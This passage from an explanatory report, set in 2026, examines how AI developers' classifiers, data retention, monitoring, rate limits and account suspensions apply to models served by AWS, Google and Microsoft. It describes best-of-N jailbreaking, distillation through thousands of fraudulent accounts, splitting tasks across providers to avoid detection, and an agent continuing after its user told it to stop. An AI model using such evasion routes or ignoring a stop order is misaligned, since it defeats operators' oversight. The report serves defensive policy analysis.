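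The third possible place for a classifier is the customer's application. The law firm could check its lawyers' questions before sending them and check the answers before displaying them. Its filter would work with any endpoint, so it could stay in place if the firm moved from Anthropic's API to Bedrock. But Anthropic could only ask the firm to update the filter, and a customer who wanted harmful answers would leave it out.

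### Automatic fallback

A refusal is less disruptive if another model can answer. On some endpoints, when a classifier declines a request to Fable 5, the API passes the request to a less capable model, such as Opus 4.8, within the same call and returns that model's answer, labelled with its name. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already written. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal.

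The customer has to turn this on, and it isn't available everywhere. These were the arrangements in late November 2026:

| Offering | Operator | Does the API retry a refused request? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Yes, in beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Yes, in beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Probably |
| Claude in Foundry, either hosting option | Anthropic | No |
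| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | No |

It is unclear whether Claude Platform on AWS still offers automatic fallback. The June edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists it as one of two places that do. The current edition lists Google Cloud's Anthropic-managed version instead and doesn't mention the AWS platform. But Anthropic doesn't list fallback among the features missing from that platform, so the service has probably kept it.

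Foundry is an exception to the general pattern because Anthropic operates both versions of Claude there but lists automatic fallback as unsupported on both. Knowing who runs a copy is therefore not enough to tell which features come with it. On Bedrock, the newer Mantle endpoint lacks the feature. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, so does the older endpoint, which is the only one on Bedrock that serves Fable 5.2. Anthropic also lists the feature as unsupported on Google's own version, formerly called Vertex AI.

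Customers on these services can write the retry into their own applications or use a ready-made component from Anthropic. AWS promised in its launch announcement that harmful prompts to Fable 5 would go to Opus 4.8, but on Bedrock the customer's software has to send them there. Loading a long conversation into another model adds a charge. According to AWS, some refusals carry a token that the application can attach to the retry to have that charge refunded.

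A stricter classifier can hurt customers more on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API. When the classifier wrongly flags a programmer's request, she still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 if the application she uses calls Anthropic directly with fallback turned on, but she gets a refusal if it calls Bedrock and its developers never wrote a retry.

The same difference can distort safety tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, a widely used program for testing models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect applies its fallback setting only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, it gives a warning and ignores the setting. By default, a refused task on those platforms usually scores zero, the same as a task the model failed.

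Customers who use automatic fallback can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's default, which depends on the category of the refusal. Anthropic can also change this default centrally. If it found that Opus 4.8 was giving dangerous answers to one category of request, it could send those requests to another model, or let the refusals stand, for everyone using the default. On Bedrock, customers set the fallback model in their own code. With automatic fallback, once a conversation has fallen back, the API keeps sending it to the second model for about an hour, so users may not notice immediately when Anthropic relaxes an overstrict classifier.

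### Filters that partners run themselves

On Azure, Microsoft puts its own filters around OpenAI's models. Its *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes classification models that check both the prompt and the answer. The default filter is also available for other text models in Microsoft's catalogue, so one improvement by Microsoft can protect models from several developers.

OpenAI has built its own classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention one with two stages, the first of which quickly checks whether a text is about biology. A fix to that classifier would reach Azure only if Microsoft installed it or made a similar change to its own filters.

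Azure customers have some control over the filters. In early 2025, any customer could set them to block content starting at low, medium or high severity, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Any customer could also turn off the filters that detect jailbreaks and copyrighted text or code, which were on by default. Doing so mainly risked losing Microsoft's protection against copyright claims, which required some of these filters to stay on. Microsoft might therefore respond to a new jailbreak by improving a filter that some customers had already turned off.

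Customers need Microsoft's permission to turn off the main content filters, fully or partly, or to use the "annotate only" setting, which labels harmful content without blocking it. They apply through a form, and government customers have a separate one. In April 2026 a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answering a customer troubled by false alarms, explained that only enterprise customers could get this permission and that a review team decided each case on its intended use. According to Microsoft, the moderator also suggested trying GPT-5.1 or 5.2, because restrictions seemed somewhat tighter on GPT-5.4. Under these rules Microsoft makes the decision, and OpenAI has no stated role.

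For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic's documentation describes no comparable setting. Customers who need fewer restrictions have to qualify for Mythos 5.

Azure customers can attach a different filter configuration to each deployment, so which deployments a fix reaches depends on what Microsoft changes. A retrained classifier should improve the scores on every deployment that uses it. A stricter default threshold would presumably not affect customers who had set their own. For customers permitted to label content without blocking it, even a much better classifier blocks nothing, and their applications have to act on the labels.

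## Misuse monitoring on partner clouds

The classifiers described so far mostly judge one exchange at a time, so an attacker can keep trying until something works. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The classifier doesn't flag the successful exchange because it has judged it harmless. But anyone who could look at the account's traffic for the whole day would see that exchange among a long run of refusals of nearly identical requests.

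Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this kind of attack to explain why the company wants prompts and answers stored for a time. Its other examples are espionage and data extortion, where each request may look like ordinary office work. Stolen logins are similarly hard to spot because the thief's requests may look odd only when compared with the owner's usual ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

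Developers also need to see traffic to make fixes. Anthropic needs examples of a new jailbreak to retrain a classifier against it, and afterwards needs to know whether attempts still succeed. On a partner-operated copy, Anthropic sees only what the partner's terms allow, and on Bedrock those terms changed twice in 2026.

### A rule that follows the model

Both changes on Bedrock stem from an Anthropic rule. The company designates some models as "Covered Models" because they are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 joined the list on 9 June 2026, their 5.1 versions on 31 August and their 5.2 versions on 9 November. Whoever serves a covered model must by default keep its prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. "These policies follow the model", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*,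 and they apply on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as on Anthropic's own services.

The rule made no difference to people using Anthropic's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models such as Opus 4.8, but no longer for the newest models.

Where Anthropic holds the data, its staff cannot read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations flagged by automated systems, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Flagged material can stay on file for up to two years, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

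A developer can impose such a rule on a partner's copy because it can refuse to supply the model otherwise. The rule only ensures that someone stores and checks the traffic. The party responsible differs between clouds, and on Bedrock it has changed from month to month.

### Bedrock in June 2026

Before Fable 5, Bedrock's model providers saw no prompts. According to an early version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS could run classifiers over prompts and answers, including those of models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock, and it used the scores to look for recurring abuse. AWS did not store the text, and no person read it. AWS might pass anonymised classifier metrics to the provider. Anthropic might have learned that more of Claude's traffic on Bedrock was scoring high for violent content, but not which customer was responsible or what they had typed.

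The Fable 5 launch on 9 June reversed this. Customers who wanted the model had to set their account or project to provider_data_share, a mode that let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and share them with Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Customers also had to accept human review. They had to turn the mode on through the API because AWS had not yet built a settings page.

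Anthropic's support article described the arrangement differently, stating that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that the two descriptions could both be true if the files stay in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing. Where the files are stored makes little difference to whether Anthropic can spot an attack, but a customer that has promised its own clients that no outsider will read their data needs a clear answer.

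Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models from every platform under a US export-control order. Customers were already objecting to the retention rule.

### The objections

Microsoft was among the first companies to restrict its employees' use of Fable 5, which it did while its lawyers reviewed the 30-day rule. At the time, it was selling the model to customers through Foundry and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, credits the technology site The Verge with the story. TechRepublic stressed that the restriction was not an outright ban. Microsoft's staff handle unreleased source code and customers' confidential information, and the company evidently did not want to leave these in another firm's logs without a legal opinion.

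Farris complained that Bedrock had lost its main selling point. Companies had approved it because it stood between them and the model's developer. With provider_data_share, Anthropic became a sub-processor, another company handling personal data on the customer's behalf. Customers therefore had to amend contracts and check their legal grounds for every project that used the model. Hospitals had a similar problem. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had an agreement with AWS covering health data but did not know whether Anthropic would sign one for Bedrock.

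Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection seems weaker because AWS is also an American company, so European customers on Bedrock had already accepted that risk. Sharing data with Anthropic mainly added a second company that could receive such a demand.

Some of the anger was about the launch. AWS introduced the setting together with the model, without warning security teams. Anyone with a suitable key could switch a whole account to data sharing in one call, and the change appeared in a different log from most Bedrock activity. AWS provided a way to block the switch across an organisation, but according to Farris it published the instructions only after the launch and never announced them. AWS could fix all of these problems without giving up retention.

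The objection to retention itself is harder to answer. The law firm from the earlier example may have a duty to keep its clients' affairs confidential, and a log held by someone else can breach that duty even if it is well run. Few of these critics disputed that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but it has not said how much of that it would have missed without stored data, so customers can't easily weigh the benefit against what they give up.

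### The current modes on Bedrock

On 7 September, a few days after Fable 5.1 arrived on Bedrock, AWS (2026) described a new mode called aws_review. AWS keeps the prompts and answers, Amazon staff do the human review, and Anthropic receives none of the content. AWS now calls provider_data_share a legacy mode and says that it does not share content with model providers "today". It has not explained the change, but the customers' objections are the most likely reason. It also has not disclosed how much content Anthropic received before the change.

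These were the modes in late November 2026:

| Mode | What AWS may keep | Who may read it | Does it allow Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | No one | Only for customers with an approved exemption |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires | Automated systems | No |
| aws_review | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS, where the provider requires human review | Yes |
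| provider_data_share (legacy) | The same as aws_review | The same as aws_review | Yes |

The customer's setting limits what AWS may do, and each model requires a minimum setting. If the law firm's account is set to none and the firm calls Fable 5.2, AWS rejects the request. If the firm chooses aws_review and calls Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, because Opus 4.8 doesn't require retention. A fifth option, inherit, passes the decision up from the project to the account, and from there to the model's default. Each Region has its own setting, so the firm could permit review for one project in one Region and leave the rest of its work unrecorded.

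According to a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable model traffic for later automated analysis, and its staff may review exchanges that a classifier has flagged. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged exchanges, also for up to 30 days, and mentions automated analysis but not staff review.

This difference matters when someone discovers a jailbreak that the classifiers had been missing. AWS could search the past month of Fable traffic for earlier uses of it. For GPT-6 Astra, AWS would have only the exchanges that a classifier had flagged at the time. It might still find the attacker through failed attempts that were flagged, but it would not have the successful attempt to learn from.

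Even the Fable record is incomplete. If Fable 5 refuses a request and the customer's software retries it on Opus 4.8, the rules for Opus 4.8 apply to the second exchange, so AWS doesn't keep it. A reviewer could see what Fable 5 had refused, but not whether the weaker model then gave a harmful answer.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google applies its version of the rule by contract. Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* once for each project before they can use a model that Google classes as "Advanced AI". The addendum lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, run automated checks on them and, where necessary, have authorised staff read them. An earlier version, from May 2026, allowed storage for up to 60 days.

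The addendum also applies to companies that resell these models through Google Cloud. If a reseller's customers have not accepted Google's terms themselves, the reseller must put equivalent obligations into their contracts and give Google the right to enforce those obligations directly. Google can therefore monitor resold use on the same terms as direct use.

In August, Google Cloud described the automated investigation as its own work, but customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had to enable sharing with Anthropic. The current text still requires this sharing, but now says that "Google and Model Providers" both run tools on the logged data. Google's wording thus gave providers a larger role while AWS was cutting off what the provider could see. All versions of Fable and Mythos are subject to logging, but the sentence about sharing names only version 5. Anthropic says that the retained data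 stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic's tools presumably examine it there. Google's employees may assess flagged prompts, contact the customer and suspend the customer's access.

Google has also extended the addendum to four OpenAI model families: Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Customers can request an exemption with zero data retention, but the model's provider must approve it.

Google's monitoring of its own models is less intrusive. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for security work, Google may keep logs for up to 30 days, but inside the customer's environment. Its software breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", which in text analysis are short overlapping fragments used to find near-duplicates. This technique is well suited to detecting best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly sends the same request with small changes. Customers with a negotiated master agreement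 are exempt from human review.

Anthropic operates the copies on Microsoft Foundry itself, so it doesn't need a partner to share anything. Customers set data retention for each Azure subscription, and a customer with zero data retention has to open a separate subscription to use a covered model. The traffic is then visible to Anthropic's systems, much like traffic on its own API.

Some customers refuse Foundry for the same reason. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models there. Another commenter expected resistance from German companies and said OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs, were much easier to get approved. They also objected to having no guarantee that processing would stay in Europe, so it is hard to say how much of the resistance came from Anthropic's role alone.

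The arrangements for covered models, and for OpenAI's strongest models, then looked like this in late November 2026:

| Offering | Who keeps the traffic | Who reviews flagged content | What the developer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Retained traffic, under its own access rules |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Retained traffic, under its own access rules |
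| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Logged data, through automated tools |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | None of the content |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Logged data, through automated tools |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, flagged exchanges only | Automated systems | None of the content |

### Leaving the logs with the customer

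OpenAI and Anthropic have both since proposed to continue monitoring without keeping their own logs. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, first, on 19 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Customers keep the prompts and answers on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only they hold. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

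OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it appeals, can show OpenAI the relevant exchanges. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

When OpenAI previewed the system, it had not published how the system works. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check the central promise that software can trace patterns through material no OpenAI employee can read. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September. It described the system as a service for its API customers and did not mention Azure or Bedrock.

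Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September, together with Fable 5.1. It designed the programme with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. Participants can store the activity data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen logins and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes one bank as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

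Under this programme, flags go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do without an Anthropic employee having to review them. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that customers still have to accept Anthropic's monitoring. They gain control over where the data is and who reads it. If a bank employee has lost a password, this could work better than review by Anthropic, because the bank can ask the employee whether they made the requests.

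This arrangement works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company trying to build a cyberweapon would receive the warning about its own project. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, which should keep most such customers out, and it says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. But Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it receives even the limited signal that OpenAI has reserved for itself.

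Separate storage could also make some attacks harder to find. If a thief stole logins from three companies and gave each account one part of a job, a detector would have to connect the parts by comparing records that are now in three companies' storage under three sets of keys. Anthropic says detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts", but it hasn't explained whether the new system can do that across customers as well as within one.

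Anthropic planned to introduce the programme in phases during the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business applications. On Bedrock, AWS grants this exemption through 31 December 2026. While it applies, nobody can search these customers' past traffic, and the only remaining safeguard is the classifiers that check each request as it arrives. Anthropic evidently thinks this an acceptable risk for established companies, although stolen corporate logins were one of its reasons for requiring retention. It reserves the right to change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

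### Supplying a detector without seeing the logs

Suppose Anthropic finds a new jailbreak for Fable 5.2 in the traffic on its own API. It can search a month of retained logs, identify the other accounts that used the jailbreak, retrain its classifier on real examples and watch whether the attacks stop. On Bedrock, Anthropic can give AWS an improved classifier and ask it to search its own logs for the same pattern. AWS has to install the classifier, run the search and have its staff judge the results, and only AWS can suspend a customer.

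Anthropic still has some power over a copy it can't see. Fable 5.1 came to Bedrock with blocking classifiers, as Fable 5 had, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic can help improve these classifiers by learning from its own traffic, because the same weights generally have the same weaknesses wherever they run. A jailbreak found on Anthropic's API will probably work on Bedrock, and a classifier trained against it will probably help in both places.

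AWS's staff review Fable traffic because Anthropic, the supplier, made human review a condition of access. Anthropic also has a say in which accounts are exempt from retention, since AWS decides on exemptions "in coordination with the model provider".

However, Anthropic can't easily check how well the new classifier works on Bedrock. If attackers adapt to it within a day, AWS may see the successful attempts while Anthropic does not. If the classifier starts refusing harmless work, Anthropic will hear complaints from customers before it sees any measurements. If an attacker splits a job between Anthropic's API and Bedrock, neither company has the whole record.

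Abuse that occurs only on Bedrock is the hardest case because it leaves no trace in Anthropic's own logs. AWS would have to notice the abuse and describe it in enough detail for Anthropic to build a fix. AWS could do this without handing over a customer's prompts, for example by writing its own version of the jailbreak. Its current documentation on retention and abuse detection describes no such report to the model's developer. Before Fable 5, AWS said it might share anonymised metrics, but the documentation no longer mentions them.

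## Rate limits and account suspension

Once monitoring identifies an abusive account, the company running the endpoint can limit the account's request rate or suspend it. Both measures are quick because the company only has to change an entry in its own records. They affect every request from that account and no others.

### How a rate limit works

Operators often enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. The "tokens" are permits to send a request, not pieces of text. Suppose an account's bucket holds up to ten permits and gains one every second, and each request uses one. If the customer sends 25 requests at once when the bucket is full, ten go through and the endpoint rejects the other 15. Five seconds later, five more can go through. Over time, the customer can average at most 60 requests a minute. If the operator slows the refill to one permit every ten seconds, that limit falls to six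 a minute.

According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, for the text a customer sends and for the text the model writes. Each limit covers a customer's whole organisation. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute and receive up to 100,000 tokens of text. A request over the limit gets an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 on that tier, and restricts how sharply an account's use can rise from one minute to the next.

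Rate limits do little against a single jailbreak. At 4,000 requests a minute, an attacker could send 200 versions of a forbidden request in about three seconds. To spread those attempts over a day, Anthropic would have to limit the account to one request every seven minutes, which would make it useless for most ordinary work. Limits are a bigger obstacle to someone who needs millions of answers, for example to train a rival model.

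An emergency cut to rate limits also has to cover every way of calling the model. Anthropic sets separate limits for a faster mode and for batches, which are large jobs that customers submit together and collect later. Lowering only the standard limit for Fable 5.2 would leave those two unchanged. A customer whom Anthropic has slowed down could still use a full allowance on Bedrock, where AWS sets the limits.

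### Suspending a direct customer

Each API request carries a credential, usually a secret string called a key, which the endpoint checks before passing the request to the model. When the operator suspends an account, it invalidates the account's keys, so new requests fail this check. If the law firm buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic can cut it off almost at once without anyone else's help.

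An operator can also cancel one key and leave the account open. This is a better response to theft than closing the account, because it stops the thief without cutting off the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Operators often wait before suspending anyone. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that a classifier rates requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

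Anthropic has moved much faster against some distillers, companies that train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It banned some of their accounts less than two hours after an attack began, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A week's warning gives an honest customer time to find the employee or user responsible, but it also gives a dishonest customer another week of access, restricted only by the classifiers.

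### Accounts with many users behind them

Suppose a legal-software company serves 3,000 lawyers through one account, and one user is misusing the model. Suspending the account would cut off everyone, and lowering its rate limit would also affect everyone. At a busy time, each lawyer might send one request a minute and the abuser ten. A cap of 1,000 requests a minute on the account would block about two-thirds of everyone's requests, and the abuser would still get about three through each minute. The software company could limit each user separately in its own application. Anthropic also lets customers divide an account into workspaces with their own limits, but the customer has to set these up.

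OpenAI's answer is the safety identifier, a label that the software company attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the label by hashing the user's username or email address. Hashing turns either one into a string that looks random but is the same each time, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving the original username or address. For people who haven't signed in, the software company can send a session ID.

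When OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier. Later requests carrying the identifier get an error, but other users keep their access. OpenAI may first take the milder step of delaying an answer until it has run extra checks. It currently restricts identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

Safety identifiers are optional, and a block lasts only if the software company keeps the blocked person from opening a new account. Each company also creates its own identifiers, so someone blocked in one product will normally have a different identifier in another, and OpenAI would have to detect the misuse again there.

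Requests sometimes pass through another company on the way to the endpoint, and that company has to forward the label. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* documents this for a service that sends requests to many developers' models. Vercel, a web-hosting company, forwards the identifier on all of these routes:

| Model and route | Field that carries the identifier | Operator that receives it |
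|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on OpenAI's API | safety_identifier | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models on Azure | safety_identifier | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | safety_identifier | AWS |
| Claude on Anthropic's API | metadata.user_id | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | metadata.user_id | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | metadata.user_id | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | metadata.user_id | Google |
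| Meta's models on Meta's service | safety_identifier | Meta |

Vercel documents only that it sends the identifier. AWS describes suspending its customers but doesn't mention blocking individual end users, so the identifier may have no effect on Bedrock. If OpenAI blocks someone, the block presumably applies only to OpenAI's own service, so that person could keep using GPT-6 Astra through a product that runs on Bedrock.

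OpenRouter, which also routes requests to many models, combines the customer's label with its own information and forwards a hashed identity when a provider requires one. If the customer supplies no label, all its users share one identity. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that a block triggered by one user can then affect the customer's whole account.

### Customers of a cloud partner

If the law firm uses Claude on Bedrock, its account is with AWS. Anthropic didn't issue the credentials and can't cancel them.

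AWS looks for violations of its own terms and the model provider's. When it finds a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply, so a firm that follows the terms could still lose access by missing the email.

Google Cloud also tends to contact the customer first. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend or end access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services more generally. A company that keeps its website and databases on Google Cloud could lose far more than access to Claude, which may make Google more cautious about cutting it off.

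Google Cloud states that Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude on its platform, so the customer has obligations to Anthropic as well as to Google. But neither cloud company's abuse-monitoring documentation gives the model's developer the power to order a suspension or sets a deadline for one. Their supply contracts with Anthropic may do so.

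Anthropic can make certain safeguards a condition of supplying a model, as it did with data retention. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company also shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers.

Anthropic has more control over the copies it operates inside other companies' clouds, because it can presumably refuse a customer's requests on its own servers. But it still relies partly on the cloud company to identify the customer. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* covers reports that Chinese companies barred from Claude reached it through overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft Azure, among other routes. Anthropic said it was improving its detection and closing such accounts worldwide.

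### Windsurf, June 2025

In early June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool. The main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and also cited a shortage of computing power. The cut was a commercial decision, but a safety suspension could affect a company in Windsurf's position in much the same way.

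Windsurf kept offering the models. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that Windsurf had some capacity from "other inference providers", but not enough to meet all demand at such short notice. The statement doesn't name these providers. Amazon and Google were the main companies running their own copies of Claude at the time, so the capacity probably came from one or both of them. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest, reported that Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the two older models.

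Windsurf removed direct access for free and trial users, but they could continue by entering their own key. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was also available that way. By 16 July, all paying users had access to Sonnet 4 without needing their own key.

Suppose Anthropic had made the same cut because someone was using Windsurf to write malicious software. Anthropic could monitor and suspend that person individually if they switched to their own Anthropic key. But if Windsurf moved their requests to Bedrock, Anthropic would not see those requests, because AWS did not share prompts with model providers in 2025.

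### Networks of accounts

Suspension is least effective against people who expect it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used commercial services that resell access.

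Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for a later, larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven laboratories in China.

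Limits on individual accounts don't stop this, partly because the average use per account is low. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, or 26 a day over 45 days. A busy programmer might send more. If Anthropic banned many of the accounts early, the daily average while they were active would have been higher, but probably still far below the standard limits.

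Anthropic describes networks that spread their traffic across its API and partner clouds. Each company can close only the accounts it holds. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, "a new one takes its place".

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that, by October, new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. Xu reports that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and imposed tighter usage limits on those that kept trying.

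Bans probably weren't the main reason for the improvement. Xu describes a reduction in how much of Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, distillers could extract. Anthropic had restricted access to this reasoning and trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it. Those measures still work when a distiller opens a new account. Anthropic also urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because distillers can move to a less protected model.

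Anthropic gave up substantial revenue by refusing this traffic. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that about 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. The figure covers all kinds of violations, but it suggests many of these customers had used Claude heavily before Anthropic caught them.

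### Unofficial resellers

Ordinary users also buy access from unofficial resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports a fast-growing trade in China. In its September report, Anthropic describes one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Closing the account would cut off all of its customers, but any of them could go to another reseller.

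In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer leading models in restricted regions without disclosing how they get access. They traced 17 such services through code published with research papers and found that 187 papers had used them. Individuals without clear public identities ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the end of the study.

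They then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services to see whether each provided the advertised model. They sent each endpoint carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with the known response patterns of different models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed this test. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

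Fingerprinting gives only probable identifications, and the other 14 services might have done better or worse. Still, some people who pay for a named model are probably getting a different one. If a reseller secretly substitutes another company's model, the developer's fixes never reach the reseller's customers, and suspending the reseller's account with the developer may not interrupt their service either.

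### Mistaken suspensions

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the programming site DEV, reports 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for that period.

The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to nearly 11% while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The 42,000 reversals are less than half a percent of all bans in the period, but many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. Many of the other bans probably hit throwaway accounts whose owners had no reason to appeal. The totals don't separate personal chat accounts from company API accounts, where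 one wrongful ban can affect thousands of people.

These figures also don't include how long appeals took. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of losing several days of work while waiting for a reply. OpenAI's identifier blocks can be harder to reverse. The company says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a false alarm could shut one person out of a product indefinitely.

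Companies can also have little time to defend themselves. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) covers an anonymous post from 24 November on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The writer said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer also said the company trained no models but ran automated tests whenever it changed its AI settings, and suspected that these tests had triggered the accusation. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November, so the story may be untrue or incomplete. The suspected cause is plausible, because automated tests can send many similar requests in a short time, as distillers do.

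A company that depends on Claude can keep an account with a second operator, such as AWS, in case Anthropic bans it by mistake. But a customer Anthropic bans for good reason can also keep using Claude through such an account until AWS suspends that account too.

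## How long a fix takes to reach partner clouds

An operator can suspend an account in minutes. A retrained classifier or repaired serving software takes longer, since someone has to test it and install it on each operator's machines. Companies rarely publish when a fix reached each cloud, but enough dates are public from three incidents in 2025 and 2026 to estimate parts of the delay. Installing software took some of the time, and people spent the rest finding the fault, arguing about it or giving permission. Better engineering would not have shortened those human steps much.

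### The routing bug of August 2025

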